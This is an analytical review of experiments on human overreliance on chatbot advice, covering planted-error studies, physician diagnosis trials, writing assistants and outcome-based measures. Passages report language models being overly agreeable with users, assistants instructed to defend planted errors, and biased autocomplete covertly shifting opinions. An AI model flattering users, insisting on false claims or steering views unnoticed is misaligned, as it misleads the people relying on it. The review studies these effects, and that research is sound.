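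| Time taken to accept advice | Acceptance happens at an identifiable moment | Only if the person submits an answer to each question |

Another assumption is that the advice doesn't depend on what the person already thinks. Researchers seldom state it because it is obviously true of a cockpit alarm. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models tend to be overly agreeable and can reinforce what users believe. If the tenant types that his landlord is surely in the wrong and the chatbot agrees, the match between their views may show only that the chatbot followed him.

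Most of these difficulties disappear when a question has a checkable answer and researchers control the reply.

### Explanations, sources and expressed doubt

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people eight hard questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw one reply per question from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared these replies with real chatbots and made half of them wrong. They also varied whether a reply included an explanation and links to three sources.

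In the table below, the last two columns apply the formulas for d′ and c to the overall agreement rates.

| Contents of the reply | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
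| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Explanations mainly raised the criterion, so people needed more doubt before they rejected an answer. Sources hardly changed the criterion but raised sensitivity from below zero to only slightly above it.

A negative d′ means that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This happened because the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. If participants resembled the people in the pilot, more than half would have given the wrong answer without Theta, so Theta accounts for less than 28.2 percentage points of the 78.2% agreement with bare wrong answers. The experiment can't give a more exact figure because it had no unaided group and recorded no first answers.

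The best kind of reply depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right half the time, and people got slightly more final answers right with sources alone (52.6%) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Theta was much less accurate than the best models.

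Source links also give researchers a simple record of checking, because software can log each click. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one for each of the four questions that came with sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37.0% of answers right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open any.

Clicking may not have caused this 13-point gap, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or already doubtful. People who opened a source when Theta was wrong still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were mostly accurate. Some may not have found the relevant passage.

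Click rates from experiments are also a poor guide to everyday checking. Before the main experiment, 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and they clicked on sources more often than participants in the main experiment did (63.8% compared with 25.8%). Having to explain themselves to a researcher may have made them more diligent.

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Kim and colleagues report that earlier experiments found some expressions of uncertainty helpful and others not. Wording does affect how readily people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's".

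These percentages describe people's readiness to rely on an answer, not overreliance. To find out whether hedging reduces overreliance, researchers have to analyze responses to right and wrong answers separately, and the model has to hedge each kind of answer as often as it does in ordinary use.

### Following a faulty assistant

Everyone in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw Theta's answer, but people with a real chatbot decide for themselves whether to ask it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let participants make that choice and included an unaided group. In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven puzzles, each with an obvious answer that was wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

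Of these participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, and briefly justify each answer.

| | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant | Not applicable | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed it after consulting it | Not applicable | 92.7% | 79.8% |
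| Final answer was right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the planted errors were mistakes that many people make without help. People without an assistant got 54.2% of puzzles wrong, and people with a faulty one got 68.5% wrong, a difference of 14.3 percentage points.

That rise is an average that includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat. If the assistant made no difference when people left it closed, the rise on puzzles for which they consulted it was

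14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

In every 100 consultations with a faulty assistant, people followed it about 80 times but gave only about 27 more wrong answers than they would have given alone. The assumption behind this estimate is reasonable because, in the second experiment, people who used the assistant no more than once performed about as well as people do without one.

Shaw and Nave call following the faulty assistant "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI system's output with minimal scrutiny. Across their three experiments, people who consulted a faulty assistant followed it in 73.2% of cases. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong in the remaining 7.1%.

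The evidence doesn't fully support the label "surrendered", because the label would cover a person who concluded that the ball costs 10 cents and then got the same answer from the assistant. It would also cover someone who examined the assistant's justification carefully and found it convincing. Researchers could identify the first person by recording an answer before the chat opened. To identify the second, they would need evidence of how that person checked the justification.

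In the third experiment, 450 people solved the puzzles, and about half of them earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. Among people who consulted the assistant, those with incentives and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for those without. They also rejected fewer of its right answers, 7.8% compared with 12.4%. Their sensitivity was therefore higher, about 1.2 compared with 0.3, which means they were better at telling wrong answers from right ones, not just more suspicious of the assistant.

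However, the people given financial incentives and feedback may have become better at the puzzles rather than at judging the assistant. On a puzzle that everyone attempted without the assistant, they were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the others. The design also doesn't separate the effect of the incentives from that of the feedback, which showed people when the assistant had misled them.

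### Physicians given flawed recommendations

A medical diagnosis needs more than a right-or-wrong score, because a physician can name the wrong disease but order the right test. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that used a scoring guide for this reason. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional references.

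The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. Three physicians who didn't know the group assignments then scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. If these scores cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

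The trial shows that the quality of the advice affected physicians' work. But it had no unaided group, so the difference could reflect the benefit of good advice as well as the harm from bad advice. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce the harm. All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which again contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average from three different language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher, though the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

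The benefit might be smaller with natural errors. A language model can probably recognise many mistakes that a researcher inserted into another model's answer, but models that learned from similar texts may share natural mistakes, and the traffic light could then be green when the advice is wrong. The average score also doesn't show whether physicians became better at rejecting wrong advice or more willing to use right advice.

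Both trials gave physicians fixed written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from such cases or other structured tasks, rather than from support during a consultation while the doctor is still gathering information. In a live consultation, a poor suggestion could affect which questions the doctor asks next, and a score for the final diagnosis wouldn't show where the consultation went wrong.

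### Errors that survive into written work

When people use a chatbot to write something, researchers can plant errors in its replies and count how many end up in the finished text. Liu and colleagues did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* with 77 people from two universities. Participants had 15 minutes per task to work with a version of GPT-4 that had hidden instructions to make particular errors and defend them.

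| Task | Planted errors | What participants could check against | Overreliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking with convincing reasons | Their own knowledge | How much worse the ranking was with the chatbot, scaled to the sample |
| Summarise a 700-word article about sneezing | 11 altered facts | The article | Errors kept / errors planted |
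| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices | The web | Errors kept / errors planted |

The ranking task needed an unaided baseline, so participants ranked items for two settings, one with the chatbot and one without. The other tasks didn't need one because someone working alone would be unlikely to give, for example, the same wrong admission price as the chatbot.

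The score for the ranking task doesn't allow comparisons between studies. The researchers measured how far each ranking was from an expert ranking, with and without the chatbot, and scaled the difference:

score = (person's difference − smallest difference) / (largest difference − smallest difference)

Suppose the differences in a sample run from −1 (the ranking improved by one place per item) to 3 (it got three places worse). A person whose ranking got one place worse scores (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. If a new participant's ranking got five places worse, the first person's score would fall to 2 / 6 ≈ 0.33, although her work hadn't changed. In the original sample, someone whose ranking was equally good with and without the chatbot would score 0.25, which looks like mild overreliance. Researchers would do better to publish the unscaled differences too.

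The scores for the other two tasks don't depend on the rest of the sample, but their denominator is the number of errors planted rather than the number each person saw. In the trip-planning task, the chatbot was supposed to give false details when someone asked about the relevant topic, so participants who asked different questions could see different errors. A participant who saw five errors and kept all five would score 5 / 20 = 25%. Another who saw all 20 and removed 14 would score 6 / 20 = 30%. The second participant would look more overreliant despite catching most of the errors, when the first caught none.

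A short text can also contain few errors because the writer left out a lot. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 40 true statements and 10 false ones, and her summary keeps 20 true and 5 false. She has dropped half of each kind, so nothing suggests that she could tell them apart. Researchers can detect this by tracking a set of true statements as well as the planted errors, then calculating sensitivity as they would for separate pieces of advice.

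### Copying, switching and pausing

Liu and colleagues also wanted to find signs of overreliance that software could detect while someone was still working. A browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. The researchers divided these records into overlapping stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar ones. They found 154 groups and kept 54 that passed consistency tests. Eighteen of these came from people with unusually high or low overreliance scores.

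The researchers then looked for patterns in these groups:

- **Copying:** High scorers in the trip-planning task often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. Low scorers did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted.
- **Reading the task first:** Some low scorers began the article and trip-planning tasks by scrolling through the task page, and no group of high scorers showed this pattern.
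- **Switching:** In the ranking task, high scorers went back to the chatbot for each item. Low scorers read its reply and then ranked several items on their own.
- **Editing:** In the article task, high scorers scrolled quickly and pasted long passages, whereas low scorers moved to particular places and changed individual words.
- **Pausing:** Nine high scorers in the ranking task stopped for a while, then typed and revised a follow-up question to the chatbot.

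The pauses show that hesitation doesn't always protect people. One participant reported arguing with the chatbot and said it "convinced me". Someone who questions a chatbot is trying to check its answer, but hasn't consulted independent information. Liu and colleagues suggest that these people sensed a problem but failed to look for outside sources. That criticism seems unfair, since the ranking task did not allow outside sources and the chatbot had instructions to defend its ranking.

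Copying is linked to overreliance partly because of how overreliance is scored. If a person pastes a paragraph with a wrong admission price into the itinerary and doesn't later remove the error, her score rises. People who use the chatbot more may also see more of the planted errors. Either effect could produce a correlation between copying and the score even if frequent copiers were no less critical of what they read.

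Liu and colleagues also mention time pressure, low motivation and lack of knowledge about the subject as possible explanations, since any of these could lead people both to copy more and to miss errors. The study also labelled each stretch of activity with the person's score for the whole task, so a careful minute by someone who later accepted ten errors counted as high-overreliance behaviour.

These patterns could help an employer or a software designer decide when to prompt someone to check. They don't justify calling someone overreliant because she pastes a lot, since she may have checked the text before copying it or may edit it later in another program. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a predictive model. A stronger test would be to randomly assign some people to an interface that makes copying harder and measure whether they keep fewer of the errors they were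 shown.

### Planting errors in generated text

Researchers who plant an error in a cockpit display need to change only a reading or a message. An error in a chatbot's reply has to fit the surrounding text, and it may have to remain plausible when participants ask questions that the researchers didn't foresee.

A false statement should differ from the true one only in the fact that matters. Liu and colleagues, for example, changed a statement that sneezing flushes out particulates to say that it flushes out cells. Kim and colleagues prepared whole replies by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct. They worded the request the same way for right and wrong answers and limited each reply to one paragraph of at most 180 words. Without these controls, wrong replies might be longer or less confident than right ones, and people might respond to those differences instead of the error. A few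 words can make a large difference, since reliance was 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

A generated error may be easier to notice if the explanation contradicts itself, as three of Kim and colleagues' 12 wrong explanations did. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The comparison is not randomised and involves only three inconsistent explanations, but it is a good reason to have several people check each reply for contradictions before the study. Researchers may decide to keep the contradictions, since real chatbots produce them too, but should then report results for those replies separately.

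The simplest way to keep an error consistent is to show everyone the same prepared reply and allow no follow-up questions, as Kim and colleagues did. This gives researchers full control but removes the conversation. The alternative is to give a live model hidden instructions that list each error and explain how to answer questions about it. Researchers should test these instructions with many wordings of the questions participants are likely to ask, because the model may correct the error or introduce new ones.

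Researchers also have to decide how the model responds when someone challenges it. Liu and colleagues told theirs to persist, and argue that real models often stick to their mistakes. This kept the errors in place, but it also meant that participants couldn't catch a mistake by objecting and having the chatbot admit it, as sometimes happens in ordinary use. People who asked sensible follow-up questions may therefore look more overreliant in this study than they would in ordinary use. Researchers could measure the effect by randomly assigning the model to defend its errors in some conversations and concede them in others.

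After each session, researchers need to check the chat log to see which errors the model produced. Suppose people keep 60% of the errors they see, but the model produces a planted error in only 90% of conversations. A researcher who assumes everyone saw the error will report 54%. A long reply may also contain an error below the part the person scrolled to, so it helps to record what appeared on the screen. Errors kept divided by errors shown is the better measure of how people respond to errors, but researchers should also report how many errors each person saw, because that depends on what the person asked.

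Researchers then have to find the errors in the finished work, which Liu and colleagues did for the trip plans using GPT-4. Automated scoring saves time when people can express the same false detail in many ways, but researchers should compare a sample of its results with human judgements. The scorer should also distinguish a plan that repeats a wrong price from one that mentions the price to correct it.

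Finally, participants need to learn what was false. Shaw and Nave debriefed theirs after each session. Liu and colleagues' consent statement says the study's purpose is to understand how people interact with a language model, and their paper doesn't describe a debriefing. Telling participants only that the chatbot made mistakes isn't enough, because they may not know which of the things they remember were wrong. Researchers should list each planted error with its correction and say that they instructed the model to make these errors. Before revealing the errors, researchers can ask participants what they noticed, which may help separate people who missed an error from those who saw it but left it in. The corrections matter most when people might act on the false information, such as advice about medicines or the law.

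## New measures for open-ended conversations

Researchers can plant an error only if they can say what counts as one, which is difficult in an open-ended conversation. For example, a woman might spend an hour talking to a chatbot about whether to take a job in another city. She asks about rents and schools, describes her doubts and has the chatbot draft a message to her employer. Some of its replies are true, some are false, and some, such as a suggestion that she would regret staying, are neither. If she moves, researchers have no answer key to check whether she made the right decision.

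Replies that are only partly right make overreliance harder to measure. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's influence can spread over many turns and change how a person sees a problem as well as what she decides. People also use the same chatbot for tasks in which success means very different things, from finding a fact to repairing a friendship. Even a choice between two options can be hard to score. If the woman accepts the chatbot's arguments for moving but stays where she is, it isn't clear whether she relied on it.

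Ibrahim and colleagues propose several new measures but don't test them.

### How much of the text survives

One proposal is to measure how much of the chatbot's text people use. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Researchers can convert it into a similarity score between 0 and 1:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

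Researchers can compare the finished work with the chatbot's text to see how much the person adopted, or with the person's own first draft to see how much she changed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 198 people wrote emails with an assistant that could give feedback but not write or rewrite anything. Someone could follow all of its suggestions without using any of its words, so the researchers collected drafts from before and after the feedback. But people also improve their drafts on a second look, so measuring how much of the change the assistant caused requires a group that revises without feedback.

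A bigger problem is that similarity doesn't show whether people kept the true claims. If a chatbot drafts a leaflet with 20 claims, three of them false, two people could each keep 18 claims as written, but one might keep all three false claims and the other only one.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| True claims kept, out of 17 | 17 | 15 |
| False claims kept, out of 3 | 1 | 3 |
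| False claims corrected | 2 | 0 |
| Share of claims in the finished leaflet that are false | 1 of 20 (5%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

Both people kept 90% of the chatbot's claims, but the first caught two of the three errors and the second caught none. Counting words instead of claims can make the first person look more reliant, even though she was more careful. If each claim is a 15-word sentence and she corrects the two errors by changing one word in each, she keeps 298 of the 300 words, or 99%. The second person deletes two whole sentences and keeps 270 words, or 90%.

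Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest scoring how similar texts are in meaning, sentence by sentence or paragraph by paragraph. This helps when someone rewrites the chatbot's ideas in their own words. It is less useful for finding corrected errors, because two sentences that differ only in a date or the word "not" can score as nearly identical.

High similarity between an AI's draft and the final text can also mean that the person was satisfied with the draft. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults rate their agreement with political proposals, list their reasons and write a paragraph about each. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from one of these three inputs, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the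 paragraphs, and most of the edits were small. Yet they preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. A similarity score can't distinguish people who left the draft unchanged because they liked it from people who didn't make the effort to edit it.

### Scoring each claim or suggestion

The leaflet example suggests a better measure, which Ibrahim and colleagues call component-level acceptance: splitting a reply into parts and recording what happens to each one. In the example, sensitivity (d′, with the log-linear correction) is about 2.2 for the first person and −0.1 for the second, although three false claims are far too few for a precise estimate.

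Ibrahim and colleagues also propose plotting how often people rely on output against how often it is correct. Suppose a chatbot's claims are right 95% of the time about museum locations and 60% of the time about ticket prices, and travellers keep 90% of each. They aren't adjusting their reliance to the chatbot's accuracy, and a warning about prices might help them.

Researchers have to decide what counts as one claim. "The clinic is free and open on Sundays" could be one claim or two, and the choice changes the score. Claims also differ in importance. A person who corrects nine spelling mistakes but misses one wrong dose has fixed 90% of the errors, yet the remaining error could still poison someone. Researchers should set the rules for splitting and weighting claims before they see the results.

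Even when a task has no single best answer, researchers can measure overreliance if some answers are clearly wrong. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days and then took a test about unusual uses for a household item. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses, and the study measured how readily they accepted impossible suggestions from an AI system. However, someone who accepts an absurd use for a household item may still be careful about advice on her marriage.

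### Influence from turn to turn

For longer conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much people adopt over a session and giving each turn an influence score. They want to know, for example, whether early suggestions anchor later decisions. In a simple version, researchers would ask the woman with the job offer to rate how inclined she is to move, from 0 to 100, before the conversation and after each reply. If her answers were 40, 45, 70 and 72, the second reply would seem to have had the most influence.

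That reply may not have caused the change. She had to type a message before reading it, and putting her doubts into words may have changed her mind. The chatbot may also have stressed the salary because she had just written that money worried her. Repeating the rating could also affect her by making her keep her answers consistent. An early reply can also do harm that shows up only much later. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* notes that errors from intermediate rounds are often hard to trace in the final result.

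Researchers can learn more by randomising one turn. They could have the chatbot's second reply discuss salary for half of the participants and friendships for the other half, and then let the conversations continue freely. A difference between the two groups' final decisions would show the effect of that reply, including its effects through the rest of the conversation. This design would not measure the effects of the other turns, and measuring every turn in a ten-turn conversation would need a very large experiment.

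*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured how a language model influenced the opinions people expressed in writing. The study asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The rest saw suggested text from a language model with hidden instructions to argue for one side. Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence.

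The groups' posts already differed in the first sentence, and the gap stayed about the same size as the posts went on. This counts against gradual persuasion, which should have widened the gap. But the sentences are an imperfect record of what the writers thought. In the groups that saw suggestions, the model had contributed to more than a third of the sentences, so its own words account for part of the gap.

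Interviews can reveal an assistant's influence even when the writer copies none of its words. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports interviews with 19 people as they watched replays of their own writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. The writers had shifted from drawing ideas from memory to evaluating and developing the assistant's ideas. A writer may reject the assistant's argument about free speech but still spend her whole essay on the topic because the assistant raised it. However, people can misremember what they were thinking, even while watching a replay.

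Some effects may take weeks to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a single conversation had no effect on emotional health, but that people who had emotional conversations over a month fared relatively worse. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the single conversation or the month, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Akbulut and colleagues found that several changes during their five-day study came mainly from repeated use, not from personalising the chatbot. But every participant used a chatbot, so answering the same questions every day could also have contributed.

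### Defining overreliance by the outcome

When advice has no answer key, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by what happens to the person. They define appropriate reliance as relying on the model and achieving the desired outcome, and overreliance as relying on it without achieving that outcome. Underreliance is not relying on the model and missing an outcome the person could have achieved only by relying on it.

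This approach is appealing because people ask for advice to get something they want, and researchers can check whether they got it. However, the definition of overreliance has a serious flaw. Suppose 100 people follow a chatbot's advice on preparing for a job interview.

| What would have happened | People |
|---|---|
| Gets the job with or without the advice | 18 |
| Gets the job only with the advice | 12 |
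| Gets the job only without the advice | 2 |
| Doesn't get the job either way | 68 |

Thirty people get the job, so the definition counts the other 70 as overreliant. The advice harmed only two of them. The other 68 faced stronger candidates or had bad luck, and ignoring the chatbot would not have helped them. Fok and Weld made this objection to grading reliance by outcomes. The definition also errs in the other direction, because it counts someone who follows terrible advice and gets the job anyway as having relied appropriately.

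Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of underreliance avoids this problem because it depends on what relying on the model would have achieved. The matching definition of overreliance would be relying on the model and missing an outcome that the person would have achieved without it. This definition cuts the count from 70 to two and amounts to the narrow one that Schemmer and colleagues use for questions with right answers.

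Suppose advice raises the success rate from 20% to 30% by helping 12 people in every 100 and harming two. A randomised trial would show the two success rates but, as in Lehner and Yeo's cancer example, not how many people the advice helped or harmed.

The desired outcome can also change during a conversation. A man who wants to save his marriage may want a divorce after a month of talking to a chatbot. If he gets one, he has achieved his new goal but not his original one. Researchers should record people's goals before the first message, although a change of mind for good reasons will then look like a failure.

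### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, measured both reliance and outcomes. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, participants reported whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

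Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The 75.6% shows that people often act in line with a chatbot's advice, or at least say they do, but it doesn't measure how much the chatbot changed what they did. Someone who already planned to see a doctor about her knee could truthfully report following the chatbot's advice to see one. Comparing the two groups doesn't correct for this, because the hobby group got different advice on different subjects.

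The researchers were concerned that more than 60% of people followed advice even when the stakes were high. That would be a sign of overreliance if the advice was poor, but serious problems often call for sensible advice with large consequences, such as applying for a new job. Automated screening of GPT-4o's replies before participants saw them, and a later manual review, found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of them. Without a measure of how good the other replies were, we can't tell from the 60% figure whether participants used good judgement.

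People who discussed a problem with the chatbot had slightly lower well-being straight after the conversation than those who discussed a hobby with it, and there was no clear difference at the follow-up. No group talked to a friend or thought about a problem alone, so talking to the chatbot may have been better or worse than either.

The trial also shows that outcomes are misleading without a comparison group. In each group, about 6% to 8% of participants got markedly worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety. Under Ibrahim and colleagues' definition, any of them who had followed the chatbot's advice in the hope of feeling better would count as having overrelied. But the rates were very similar in the hobby group, so there is no sign that the advice made people worse.

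Good outcomes are just as easy to misread. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Those who act on advice may simply have more energy or motivation. Testimonials call for the same caution. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app, reports that 58% of participants described better overall well-being when asked what using it was like. The paper cites these comments to support its measured results, but the comments alone could not show that the app had helped.

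A trial's comparison group determines what it can show about reliance. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared two chatbots designed to prepare patients for a doctor's appointment against a plainer chatbot. Patients more often felt prepared after using the specially designed chatbots. This result can help a developer choose between chatbots, but it doesn't show whether patients would have prepared better with pen and paper. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) draws on a trial with a closer unaided comparison, in which some participants reflected on their careers with a chatbot and others did the same activities in a written journal. The two groups wrote nearly the same amount, so a difference in effort would be unlikely to explain any difference in their later decisions.

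### Opinions that move toward the assistant's

Experiments on writing assistants more often include people who work without one. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 35% of people who wrote without help later said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant had argued that it was. The assistant that argued the opposite moved opinions the other way by a similar amount.

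The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed participants to it. They asked afterwards what participants had thought beforehand, but the assistant had affected those answers too. A later study by some of the same researchers avoided this problem by asking people weeks in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants and covered subjects such as standardised tests and the death penalty. In the second, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward the assistant's side, while people who wrote alone did not.

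In the first experiment, the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of its suggestions. Any measure based on text overlap or accepted components would score these participants at zero. Because they chose not to accept suggestions, they may have differed from the people who wrote alone. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with an assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so this group probably started further than average from the assistant's position, which would make the shift harder to detect.

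People ought to change their minds when they meet a good argument, so a change of opinion isn't necessarily overreliance. Researchers need to tell whether people responded to the arguments or to something else. In the first experiment, a third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. Their opinions moved less than those of people who saw suggestions as they typed, so the content of the arguments may not explain the whole effect. However, the list and the suggestions also appeared at different times, and people may have skimmed the list.

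Search engines allow a similar test. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people viewed mock search results on disputed issues. Those who saw an AI summary expressed attitudes closer to its view than those who saw none, and the effect was stronger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. Placement doesn't affect whether a summary is right, so the difference may reflect overreliance. But people may also have been more likely to read a summary at the top, and learning from what they read wouldn't in itself be overreliance.

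Another possible standard is whether AI has effects that people say they don't want. Röttger and colleagues asked more than 10,000 readers, who didn't know that AI had written any of the paragraphs from the study, to rate them. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, yet they approved text that did.

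This measure is promising for writing that has no answer key, because it judges writers by their own wishes. However, it doesn't show which paragraph was closer to what a writer believed. Someone who writes poorly may understate her view, and the AI version may express it better. Researchers could check this by asking readers to guess the writer's initial agreement rating and seeing which paragraph led to better guesses.

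In the second experiment that Dolan describes, telling people about the assistant's bias didn't reduce its influence. Röttger and colleagues found that telling writers how AI tends to distort their views had no reliable effect on how often they edited its text. People often don't notice the influence. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people with a biased assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Asking users whether a chatbot swayed them is therefore a poor way to measure its influence.

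### Designing a study of advice

These studies suggest how to test reliance on advice about decisions such as whether to accept a job in another city. Researchers would recruit people who have such an offer and a few weeks to decide.

Before using a chatbot, participants rate how inclined they are to accept, list their reasons, and state what they want from the decision and which steps they already plan to take. Without this record, researchers can't tell whether the advice changed someone's mind or matched what they already planned to do. Researchers could ask only a random half of the participants these questions to test whether answering commits people to a view. The record doesn't show what people would have decided after a few more weeks of thinking, because many would have changed their minds without the chatbot.

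The next step is to randomly assign people either to discuss the decision with a chatbot or to spend the same time writing about the same questions. Researchers should compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who never take part. Across the career trial and an earlier study with a similar chatbot, 185 of the 222 people assigned to the chatbot began a conversation, and they may have been more motivated than those who didn't. People in the writing group may also consult a chatbot at home, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller. Random assignment shows the average effect of the chatbot, but not which part of the conversation caused that effect or whether anyone relied on the chatbot too much.

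Researchers can measure overreliance more directly by varying the reasons the chatbot gives. Suppose 40% of the writing group decide to move. Researchers have the chatbot advise two other groups to move, giving one group strong reasons and the other weak reasons.

| | Strong reasons | Weak reasons |
|---|---|---|
| If people weigh the reasons | 60% move | 43% move |
| If people follow the recommendation itself | 60% move | 58% move |

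In the second case, weak reasons persuade people almost as well as strong ones, which suggests that people are following the advice without judging it. Researchers can detect this without knowing whether anyone should change their mind. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Landes and colleagues, in which people rarely adopted moral advice that was badly justified.

The method depends on agreement about which reasons are weak, so independent judges should rate them beforehand. Pushing people into moving house with bad arguments would be wrong, so researchers could use invented dilemmas or let the chatbot argue for either of two choices that experts consider reasonable. But people may weigh reasons differently when nothing is at stake, and well-argued advice for either choice wouldn't show how they respond to bad advice.

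Raters who don't know which group a participant was in then score each decision and the reasons for it. They might score whether the participant considered the main downsides, checked important facts and chose in line with her stated goals. If participants write their reasons with the chatbot's help, its style could reveal their group or raise their scores because the writing is polished. Readers in the study by Röttger and colleagues rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative on a 100-point scale. To reduce this risk, researchers could have participants explain their decisions aloud, without the chatbot, and give raters a plain summary.

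Raters may also disagree. When Luettgau and colleagues had professionals rate how harmful pieces of advice were, their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers should therefore have several people rate each decision and publish how closely they agreed. Even when raters all agree, they can judge only the reasoning, and a well-reasoned decision can still turn out badly.

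Finally, researchers contact everyone again to learn what they did and how it went. It is better to ask both groups about the same actions than to ask only whether they followed the advice, since the writing group received none. If the chatbot advises everyone to visit the new city first, and 70% of its users go compared with 50% of the writing group, the advice led to about 20 extra visits per 100 people. Counting only the chatbot's users would suggest that 70% had followed it. Records made at the time are more reliable than memory. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, participants logged their meals every day. For a move, researchers could ask for train tickets or a signed contract.

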